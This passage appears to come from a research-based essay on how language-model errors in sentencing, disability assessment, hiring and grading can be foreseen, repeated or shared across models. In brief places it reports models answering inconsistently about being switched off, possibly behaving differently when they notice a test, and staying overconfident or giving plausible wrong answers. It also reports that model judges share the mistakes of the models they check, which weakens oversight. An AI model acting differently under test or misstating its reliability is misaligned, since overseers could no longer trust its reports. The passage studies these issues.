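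The models gave a prison term in months for each version, and the researchers compared versions of the same case. They measured how often the sentence changed at all, which they call inconsistency, and whether it changed in a particular direction, which they call bias. They also checked whether a model came closer to the real judges' sentences for one group than for another. The last two measures can differ. In a hypothetical example from the paper, judges sentence both men and women to 150 months, while a model gives men 100 months and women 200. The model is heavily biased against women but equally inaccurate for both sexes, because it is off by 50 months for each.

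Hu and colleagues found all three problems across the 16 models, with the strongest biases on demographic details. Size, release date and country of origin made no significant difference, so an institution could not have counted on a newer or larger model to be fairer. Bias tended to be lower where sentences changed more often, perhaps because the changes went in both directions and partly cancelled out. More accurate predictions of the real sentences went with more bias, possibly because the models had learned the judges' habits along with the usual length of sentences. The researchers had similarly worried beforehand that a model trained on judgments might learn to sentence more harshly whenever a file mentions a higher court, because serious cases tend to go to higher courts.

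Some of the inconsistency is probably ordinary variation between runs. The study can't show whether the models are more biased than judges, because no judge sentenced the altered cases.

The order of the evidence should not affect a verdict either. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified criminal cases adapted from an earlier experiment with people. They varied the order of the incriminating and exonerating evidence, and whether the model had to give an interim opinion on guilt before its final one. The order clearly affected GPT-4o's judgements. Asking for an interim opinion also affected them, but not in the way it had affected people. GPT-5.2 showed similar but weaker effects. Prompts based on current advice on prompting did not reliably remove the effects in either model.

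A sympathetic defendant did not affect GPT-4o's decisions in one experiment, but the order of the evidence did in another. The reason may be that the law leaves more open in some cases than in others. The war-crimes appeal came with a precedent that favoured one side, and the car accident had a definite legal answer. But no statute fixes the exact number of months for a theft, or how far an alibi outweighs a witness. Huang's yes–no tests showed that the wording of a moral question affects a model's answer most when the model is almost evenly split between yes and no, and irrelevant facts may affect legal decisions in the same way. If so, a model's perfect score on choice of law is a poor predictor of how fairly it would sentence.

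### Disability assessments in Poland

Decisions about benefits often depend on vague words. In Poland, boards of doctors, psychologists and other professionals decide whether a disabled person needs constant or long-term care because of a very limited capacity for independent living. Disabled people and their families call this question "point 7", after its number on the certificate. An assessment sometimes takes less than ten minutes. If the board answers yes, the family can receive essential support, for example when a parent has to give up paid work to provide care.

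*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 physicians and 17 psychologists with seven models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3.6-27B. The experts and models read fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD or dyslexia, rated each person's functioning from 1 to 5, and answered point 7 with yes or no. Each expert assessed ten cases, and each model assessed 20 cases three times.

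To test for anchoring bias, Wodziński and colleagues moved a person's difficulties to the beginning of some descriptions. To test for representativeness bias, they attached a photograph in which the person looked unhappy rather than neutral or cheerful. Neither change significantly affected the experts or the models. The researchers concede that the changes may have been too subtle, and the samples were small.

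The difference between the two professions was clearer. Psychologists answered yes in an average of 5.35 cases out of ten, compared with 3.67 for physicians and 3.57 for models, although physicians and psychologists rated people's functioning about equally. Under the regulation, the question is whether someone can meet their "basic life needs" without help, and interviews suggest that the professions answered differently because they understood this term differently. Most psychologists included emotional, social and communication needs, while most physicians thought of eating, dressing, walking and getting out of bed. Most of the models' definitions matched the physicians'. Claude Sonnet 4.6's definition also mentioned communication, but its rate of yes answers did not reflect this.

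Wodziński and colleagues regard the narrow definition as a reductionist bias that the models share with physicians. As with sympathy in court, whether it is an error depends on what one thinks the law is for. The regulation refers to an impairment of bodily function, which supports the physicians' reading, but the World Health Organization's classification of disability also includes participation in social life, which supports the psychologists'. The boards may already give less weight to opinions that differ from a physician's, and a model brought in as an independent second opinion could repeat the physician's view.

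The paper also reports that both groups were inconsistent. Neither the experts nor the models showed a significant link between rating people's functioning lower and saying yes to point 7 more often, though one would expect such a link. This is weak evidence of inconsistency, because the analysis appears to compare ratings with each assessor's total number of yeses, not with the answer in each case. An assessor who said yes for exactly the people he rated lowest could therefore still look inconsistent.

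The scatter in the number of yeses is more informative. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far assessors typically fall from their group's average, was 2.68 for the models, 2.00 for the physicians and 2.21 for the psychologists. Boards that used different models would therefore not have agreed with one another any better than boards of people. A single model for the whole country would remove most of that variation, but would apply its own reading of "basic life needs" to every applicant. (The paper counts the three runs of each model as separate assessors, so its significance tests look stronger than seven models can justify.)

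On a questionnaire about willingness to admit that one might be wrong, the models averaged 41 points out of 45 and the experts averaged 29. The scores were unrelated to how often either group said yes or how it rated functioning, so a supervisor could not have relied on a model's professed humility as a sign of careful judgement.

### Judges' decisions in real courts

None of these experimental decisions affected anyone, and no appeal court would review them. This probably matters most for the comparison with GPT-5. Klerman and Spamann interpret their results as a sign that the law does little to constrain judges without outside pressure, such as appeals or public scrutiny. Judges face that pressure in court, so they may follow the law more closely there than they did in the experiment.

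*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes work that compared judges' real decisions to release defendants with an algorithm's predictions of who would commit a crime. Stricter judges did not give priority to high-risk defendants when they detained more people, as they should have if they were stricter because they were more cautious about risk. Judges handled high-risk defendants especially badly compared with the algorithm. The review concludes that judges give too much weight to striking information and often rely on facts that are only loosely related to the risk.

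Algorithms do not always outperform people. *Man and machine* also covers research on the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that American courts use. Its recommendations misclassified defendants more often than judges deciding alone, wrongly predicted reoffending more often, and were harsher than necessary on cash bail. Laboratory comparisons of people and risk scores have also had mixed results. In some, people received help that judges do not get in practice, or tidier information than the police reports, victims' statements and clinical assessments that judges have to work through.

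These algorithms were risk scores, so their record is better evidence about judges than about language models. But the complaint about tidy information applies equally to the car accident and the war-crimes appeal, where the researchers had already settled the facts. A model that applies the law perfectly to settled facts may still do badly in a trial where the parties dispute what happened.

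## Whether a model's errors can be foreseen

How well people can foresee a model's errors depends partly on how much of the error is random. If a model makes the same mistake on every case of a certain kind, the institution using it can learn to recognise those cases and choose to check them. When the model's answer to the same case varies between right and wrong, the institution can at best estimate the probability of an error.

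### Running the same task thirty times

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the random part. Their study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They gave each model the same tasks at least 30 times, split its error into bias and variance, and worked out what share of the error was variance. They call this share error-incoherence:

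incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

They add up the variance and the error separately over all the questions, then divide the total variance by the total error. A score of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a score of 1 means its errors vary with no consistent bias. The five model valuations in the insurance example, with a bias of 15 and a variance of 5.2, would score 0.02.

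Most of the tasks have right and wrong answers instead of amounts of money, so the researchers treat each answer as a set of probabilities, one for each option. Their main measure uses logarithms, but a version with squares gave similar results and is easier to follow. If a question has two options and the model picks the wrong one with probability p, the squared bias is 2p², the variance is 2p(1 − p) and the total error is 2p. Incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, or 1 − p. For a set of such questions, it is the chance that an error picked at random will not recur when the model answers the question again.

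Two models with the same error rate can differ completely on this measure.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern | Wrong 10% of the time on every case | Always wrong on one case in ten, always right on the rest |
| Error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Incoherence | 0.9 | 0 |
| Two runs disagree | 18% of cases | Never |
| Two runs are both wrong | 1% of cases | 10% of cases |

Random errors are harder to foresee than consistent ones, but easier to catch by repeating the decision. Nobody can foresee which of model A's decisions will be wrong, but an office that runs every case twice and sends the disagreements to a person will miss only 1 per cent. A second run doesn't help with model B, because it makes the same errors again. Someone who has worked out what the bad cases have in common can predict those errors perfectly, but nobody else can see them.

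(With more than two options, a model can also be inconsistent without ever being right, by spreading its answers over several wrong ones.)

### Longer reasoning, harder questions, larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all current in the summer of 2025 and since replaced. The tasks included two multiple-choice exams, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), and SWE-bench, in which a model fixes bugs in real software and automatic tests check the fixes. The models also answered questions about themselves, such as whether they would object to being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers to one of these questions on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose that example because it was among the most extreme.

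The clearest result is that a model's errors were less consistent on questions it reasoned about for longer. The same was true when it took more actions while repairing software. Models usually reason longer about hard questions, so difficulty alone could explain this. To check, the researchers compared a model's answers to the same question. The answers with longer reasoning were about as accurate as those with shorter reasoning, but their errors were much less consistent. Unusually long reasoning is therefore a sign that a second run may give a different answer, but it is weak evidence that the present answer is wrong.

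In the Qwen3 family, which runs up to 32 billion weights, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the remaining errors also became more consistent with size. On the hardest questions, they became less consistent because variance fell more slowly than bias did, though this trend was noisy. The Gemma 3 family behaved similarly, but Llama 3's errors did not become less consistent with size on the hardest MMLU questions.

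Raising a model's reasoning budget setting improved accuracy and made errors slightly more consistent in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging had a bigger effect. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias did not change. Averaging works for a written opinion but is much less useful when the model acts as it goes along, because actions such as payments can't be averaged once they have been made.

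A single trial can lead a buyer to rank an unreliable model among the best. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models three times each as tools for automating assessment in medical education, and several that were flawless on one run failed outright on another.

### Objections to the measure

Critics of *The Hot Mess of AI* point out that incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can be high even when the total error is tiny. A model with a squared bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 has an incoherence of 0.999, although it is hardly ever wrong. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question scores 0. Hägele and colleagues reply in a revised blog post that the measure is meant to separate the type of error from the rate of error, and that they care mainly about what the errors look like. That is a fair answer as long as nobody reads a high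 score as a sign of a bad model, but an insurer needs to know both the incoherence and the error rate.

The critics also doubt that larger, more capable models are more incoherent. The paper's abstract says this is true "in several settings", but in many of the comparisons consistency stayed the same or improved with size. The claim rests on the noisy result for hard exam questions and two other experiments. In one, eleven people ranked animals, organisations, famous humans and AI models, some by intelligence and others by how consistently each seemed to pursue a goal. In the other, the researchers trained very small networks, of at most 5 million weights, to find the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. The revised post describes the relationship with size as inconsistent and calls the effect of long tasks the most robust finding, which seems right.

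Even that finding could be close to trivial. Harder tasks produce more random errors, so the random share of errors must rise unless systematic errors grow as fast. The best answer to this objection is the comparison of long and short answers to the same question, because it holds difficulty constant.

Another criticism is that incoherence mixes several kinds of failure. Suppose a model wrongly approves a claim that the policy excludes. It may have read the exclusion on page 2 and lost track of it by page 90. It may never have opened the annex that contained the exclusion. Or it may have had the exclusion in view and given it too little weight. All three can occur on some runs and not others, and so count as variance, but they need different remedies. One critic proposes to tell them apart by repeating the exclusion just before the decision to see whether the error disappears, then letting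 the model ask for more documents. He would treat any remaining errors as faulty judgement. He expects lost information to explain most of the variance on long tasks. If he is right, an office could prevent many apparently random errors by changing how it presents the file. The paper does not sort its errors this way, so his explanation remains a guess.

The researchers also suggest that the failures of more advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Results on exam questions and software repairs are weak evidence for that, and which decisions to check does not depend on whether it is true.

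### Experts who judge the same case twice

People, including experts, are inconsistent too. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 examiners pairs of prints that they had already compared about seven months earlier. Examiners who had first decided that two prints matched reached the same decision about nine times in ten, as did those who had decided that the prints did not match. Most of the changes were to "inconclusive". The examiners repeated none of their four false matches and 30 per cent of their missed matches.

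If the chance that an error recurs is 30 per cent, the incoherence is about 0.7. This conversion is rough, because the examiners could give a third answer and made few errors. But it suggests that most of a fingerprint examiner's errors also come from inconsistency between one occasion and the next. Examiners were less consistent on the comparisons they rated as difficult, much as the models were on hard questions.

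Estimates of quantities vary more. In *Inconsistency of expert judgment-based estimates of software development effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007) asked seven software professionals to estimate how long various tasks would take, and included six of the tasks twice without telling them. The same person's two estimates for the same task differed by 71 per cent on average.

Randomness alone does not distinguish models from people, but it is quicker to measure in a model. A fingerprint laboratory has to wait months for its examiners to forget a case before it can test them on it again. An office can run a model on the same file thirty times in a morning, and each run starts without any memory of the last.

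### What users expect of a model

Knowing that an error is likely in a given kind of case is a separate matter, and in practice the person who judges this is usually the user. Someone who has watched a colleague do a few jobs well has a fair idea which others to hand over. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied whether the same habit works with models. (Mullainathan is the economist who had argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people.)

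The paper begins with a hypothetical example in which the more capable of two models performs worse in use. The first model can do only arithmetic, and its user, having noticed this, gives it only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Its user sees it solve the advanced problems, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it questions from all three subjects. If the questions divide equally among the subjects, the second model gets a third of them wrong, because its user did not expect it to fail at the simpler calculus.

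To measure people's expectations, the researchers showed participants a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then revealed how a model had done on a different question and asked for a new estimate. This produced 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates; a correct answer about a television comedy, for example, did not affect what they expected on arithmetic. Failures changed estimates more than successes did. People trusted a model less on hard questions after it failed an easy one, but only slightly more after it answered an easy one correctly.

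These judgements were regular enough that BERT, a small language model, could predict when people would change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues used BERT as a stand-in for people and compared the expectations it predicted with the actual results of eight models. Their score rewards confidence in answers that turn out right and doubt about answers that turn out wrong. If a user requires 90 per cent certainty before relying on the model, doubt about a wrong answer counts nine times as much as confidence in a right one. At 99 per cent, it counts 99 times as much.

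| Certainty the user requires | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 turbo | Llama-2 (7B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.494 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 | 0.396 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.390 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.388 |

GPT-4 matched people's expectations best for a casual user but came last of all eight models for a very cautious one, because people were too ready to trust it on the questions it got wrong. The differences in the bottom rows are small and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so they are at most weak evidence of a reversal. The result is also dated, since all of these models have gone out of use or been overtaken, and people have had two more years to learn what models are like.

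### Failures at easy tasks

People judge where a model will fail mainly by how hard the task looks. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is a reliable guide. They gave five kinds of task to 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023 and including GPT-4. The tasks were additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and rearrangements of text, such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. They used a study with human participants to score the difficulty of every item, and put each item to the models in 15 different wordings.

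The models' accuracy almost always fell as the items became harder for people. But there was hardly any range of items easy enough that a user could stop checking the answers. The models could add numbers of 50 digits or more and still make mistakes on a request such as "Add 3913 and 92". GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on items of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on the easy ones. The exception was simple science questions, which GPT-4 answered almost perfectly.

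Zhou and colleagues also counted how often a model avoided a question instead of answering it. The early models did so often, if only by producing text that was not an answer. The later ones, which developers had fine-tuned to be helpful, were right more often, but they also gave a plausible wrong answer in many cases where an older model would have given none. The people who checked the answers frequently overlooked these errors, including on hard questions, whereas users of the older models could tell when they had received no usable answer.

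It is uncertain how much of this still applies to current models. In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same faults in o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They call the examples anecdotal, and a collection of failures cannot show how common failures are. Those models are also about two years old. Attempts to predict errors statistically provide better evidence on newer models.

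### Forecasting from the demands of a question

A model's average score gives the same forecast for every question, so it does not show which cases to check. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead forecast success on individual questions by rating what each question demands.

The researchers wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention, or understanding what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. A rating of 0 means that the question makes no such demand, and the top band starts at 5. For example, a well-known puzzle that asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was out might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.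 A nineteenth rating records how hard the answer is to guess, since a multiple-choice answer can be right by luck. A language model used these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

The researchers then put the questions to 15 models, from OpenAI's old Babbage to o1, and recorded which ones each model got right. For each model, they trained a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, using only the question's 19 ratings and not the question itself.

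The usual measure of such a forecast is AUROC, the chance that it gave better odds of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones. Calibration error is the typical gap between the predicted and actual rates of success. The last column illustrates how useful the scores would be to an office whose model is wrong on 16 per cent of its cases, as o1 was on these questions. It assumes that the predicted risks of error for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

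| Questions to forecast | AUROC | Calibration error | Share of all errors found by checking the riskiest fifth of cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.01 | about 60% |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 | about 55% |
| From entirely new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 | about 47% |

Checking a random fifth of the decisions would find 20 per cent of the errors, so using the forecast to choose which fifth to check finds two to three times as many. On new tasks, however, roughly 9 per cent of the unchecked decisions would still be wrong.

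More capable models were not harder to forecast. On familiar tasks, forecasts scored 0.88 for GPT-4o, the highest of any model, and 0.85 for o1, but below 0.8 for the two oldest and weakest models. On new benchmarks, scores fell most for reasoning models such as o1, by 0.05 to 0.11, and barely fell for the largest non-reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues think forecasts weaken on new material mainly because their training questions covered too few combinations of demands. They also had too few questions hard enough to make the best models fail.

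They compared their method with two that use the wording of the question. One of these, a fine-tuned Llama model, did equally well on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped drastically on new benchmarks. It had apparently learned surface features that predict errors in one exam but not in another. An institution's own cases are always a new benchmark, so the most useful method is the one that generalizes best.

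Zhou and colleagues published a later version of the work in Nature in April 2026. Each forecast applies to only one version of a model, so an office that upgrades would have to run the test questions again and fit a new forest. Nearly all the questions come from exams with known answers, and nobody has shown that the scales measure what makes it hard to assess a disability or decide a criminal sentence.

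### Stated confidence

The simplest way to predict a model's errors would be to use the confidence level it gives with each answer. This works only if the confidence levels are calibrated and differ between cases. If a model is right 84 per cent of the time and gives 84 per cent confidence for every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence levels do not help a user decide which answers to check.

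*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with several chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that have since been replaced. Both estimated their scores before and after tasks such as trivia quizzes and identifying sketches. Both tended to be overconfident beforehand, but people usually lowered their estimates afterwards, while the chatbots often did not. Gemini identified, on average, fewer than one of 20 sketches correctly, but afterwards estimated that it had got about 14 right.

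Human experts do not set a high standard for foreseeing errors. In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests* (Meyer, Payne and colleagues, 2013), 118 doctors diagnosed two easier and two harder cases. They got 55 per cent of the easier cases right and 6 per cent of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. A colleague who relied on these doctors to say when they needed help would have missed nearly all the cases where they did. Like Kahneman's underwriters, the doctors had no chance to learn the right answers as they went along.

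Asking a model for probabilities does not remove the inconsistency between runs either. In the exam experiments, Hägele and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini state the probability that each option was correct, so that the models could express doubt. Their errors still became less consistent as their reasoning grew longer. A model may therefore give one option a 90 per cent probability on one run and a different option the same probability on the next, and an office that sees only one run will not know that the answer varies.

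Two other signals look more promising than a model's stated confidence, and neither requires the model to judge its own reliability. One is the random forest's prediction, which needed only a record of the model's past successes and failures and had a calibration error of 0.01 on familiar tasks. The other is a near-tie between a model's ratings of two options, which was a warning sign in Huang's tests.

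### Which part of Schneier and Sanders's claim holds

Schneier and Sanders claimed that model errors seem to occur at random times, do not cluster by topic, and are stated as confidently as correct answers.

The claim that errors do not cluster is wrong, at least for the models that researchers have tested. If errors were spread evenly, forecasts based on a question's demands would do no better than chance, but the ability scales score well above 0.8 on familiar tasks. The clusters can be narrow enough for a specialist to name. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found accuracy close to the maximum overall, with errors concentrated in two kinds of question: those that require revising a probability given new evidence, and those on which scientific knowledge is still changing. A hospital could write a rule to send both kinds to a geneticist. Even in 2023, models failed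 much less often on tasks that people find easy, so the data do not support the suggestion that a model is as likely to say that cabbages eat goats as to fail at calculus.

The models did fail on easy cases, however, and this is the main valid part of the complaint. An institution can usually skip checking a human expert's work on easy cases. It could seldom do so with the models that Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested, and no comparably systematic test shows that it can with today's models.

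The claim about randomness holds best for long and difficult tasks, where much of the error changes from run to run. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking several times and combining the answers, which suits errors of that kind. The experiment with o4-mini confirms that this removes only variance. They are right about the confidence of the chatbots in the 2025 comparison, but the contrast with people is weaker than they suggest. Someone who does not know calculus will often admit it, but the doctors facing the harder cases mostly did not realise how far those cases exceeded their abilities.

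All these forecasts come from tests. If a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, its errors in the test may be a poor guide to its errors in real use.

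## Errors that many models share

A person looking for a job or a loan usually applies to several institutions, and one institution's mistake does less harm if the next one decides correctly. That happens less often when the institutions make mistakes about the same people, and their average accuracy does not measure this overlap.

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five reject her in 0.2⁵ of cases, or 0.032 per cent. If they all use the same model and it gives each of them the same verdict, all five reject her in 20 per cent of cases.

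| | Five independent employers | Five employers with one model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of wrongful rejections | 1 | 1 |
| All five reject her | 0.032% | 20% |
| None rejects her | 33% | 80% |

Suppose qualified applicants each apply to five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20 per cent of them. If the employers decide independently, two-thirds of the applicants are wrongly rejected at least once, but almost all get an offer somewhere. If the employers share a model, most applicants get no rejections, but a fifth get no offer at all. An audit of any single employer would find the same error rate in both cases. Real markets lie in between. If the employers used a shared model for half of the applicants and decided independently on the rest, their error correlation would be 0.5, and all five would reject a qualified applicant about 10 per cent of the time.

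A shared algorithm can also harm the employers that use it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. Suppose two firms take turns to hire one person each from three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. Each firm's own recruiter ranks the outstanding candidate first 50 per cent of the time, second 25 per cent and last 25 per cent. An algorithm ranks her first 60 per cent of the time, second 15 per cent and last 25 per cent, so either firm alone would do better with the algorithm. But if both firms use it, they share one ranking and neither hires her when she is last, so she is hired 75 per cent of the time. With two independent recruiters she is hired 81 per cent of the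 time, because the second may choose her after the first has passed her over. Her chance of being hired is highest when only one firm uses the algorithm, at 84 or 85 per cent depending on which firm picks first.

Monoculture may cause only a small loss to the market as a whole. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on this loss for one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there poses no grave risk to overall welfare. The limit applies only to the total loss, so an individual applicant could still be rejected by every firm.

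### The same wrong answer

Employers could avoid a monoculture by buying different models, if different models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models both got a question wrong, the researchers checked whether they had picked the same wrong answer. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 exam questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face.

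When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

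Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than others, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Sharing a basic design added another 8 points on Hugging Face. But accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers more often than two average models did, by about 13 points on HELM and 5 on Hugging Face. An employer who chooses a different supplier from a competitor's but buys an equally good model may therefore get less diversity in errors than expected.

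These models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer tests have similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

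### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate hiring. In the first simulation, every firm was filling the same job and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. If all the firms used one model, 75 per cent would get none, because every firm would pick the same quarter. Some of the résumés were a poor fit for the job, so not all of these exclusions were mistakes.

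In the second simulation, 30 firms each hired one of the 60 applicants, who could choose between offers. Shared software could therefore change who got jobs, but not how many people did. Among the markets that used models, firms were worst at hiring the applicants whom people had rated highest when they all used the same model, and best when they used the newest models from five companies. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

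The applicants who found jobs did best when all firms shared one model, because a few people received offers from many firms and could take the one they liked most. Sharing a model also made it less useful to apply widely. If firms chose at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, but only about twice as likely if all firms used the same model. That is fairer to people who have little time for applications, but someone the model underrates can't make up for it by applying to more firms.

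The market was artificial, and the "true" ratings were the researchers' own opinions of 450 pairs of résumés and jobs. Still, the simulation shows that some participants benefit from monoculture, and that auditing one firm at a time would miss the exclusions, regardless of who is legally liable for the shared software.

### Using one model to check another

An institution with too few human checkers may use a second model to check the first. The second model catches an error only if it gets that case right, so the check helps little when both models tend to get the same cases wrong.

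Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Counting how often they agree is not enough, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. The measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement or CAPA, removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

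CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA compares two models' observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options and averaged over the questions. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. For example, two unrelated models that are each right on 80 per cent of a set of four-option questions would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent and share a wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 = 1.3 per cent, so chance agreement is 65.3 per cent. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 80 per cent, their CAPA is (0.800 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653) = 0.42. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated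 models would, and the maximum is 1.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes, as measured by CAPA. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend. As models improve, people find it harder to spot the remaining mistakes, and institutions have more reason to have another model do the checking. If the trend continues, that second model will be more likely to make the same mistakes.

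The researchers also had nine models mark written answers from 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 per cent of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51 per cent against Qwen2.5-7B's 41 per cent. Kim and colleagues similarly found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves.

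A test from autumn 2026 suggests that using a different kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Jev, a program that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. All four graded essays, chatbot replies and other material that people had already graded. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96 per cent of the time, whereas about 50 per cent would be expected if their errors were independent. Passing Jev's doubtful cases to a language model beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. However, some of these errors may reflect a different grading convention, since Jev and all three language models were stricter than the human graders on most of the graded scales.

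### How many opinions a panel is worth

Adding more models to a panel has a limited effect for the same reason. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the scatter only as much as this number of independent judges would:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The five insurance assessors whose deviations had a correlation of 0.5 were thus equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. Three papers from 2026 apply the formula to panels of models: *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and *SynthAVE*, which concerns product data for online shops.

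| Paper | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |

As a panel grows, its effective number of independent judges approaches 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judges. At a correlation of 0.39, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. Mixing model families helps somewhat, since the correlation in *SynthAVE* was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families.

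In the nine-judge panel, all nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these shared mistakes, the models wrongly answered "contradiction", which was the right answer on only 16.5 per cent of all items. Errors with such a clear pattern are predictable, but someone has to compare the models' answers with the correct ones to find the pattern, because a unanimous panel gives no sign of an error.

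For numerical estimates, averaging over models may not remove any bias. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make 529 rough estimates of unknown quantities. Averaging over all 15 did not reduce the bias, because the models tended to err in the same direction on the same items. If their biases had been independent, averaging would have reduced the bias by a factor of about 3.9.

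### Forecasts of real events

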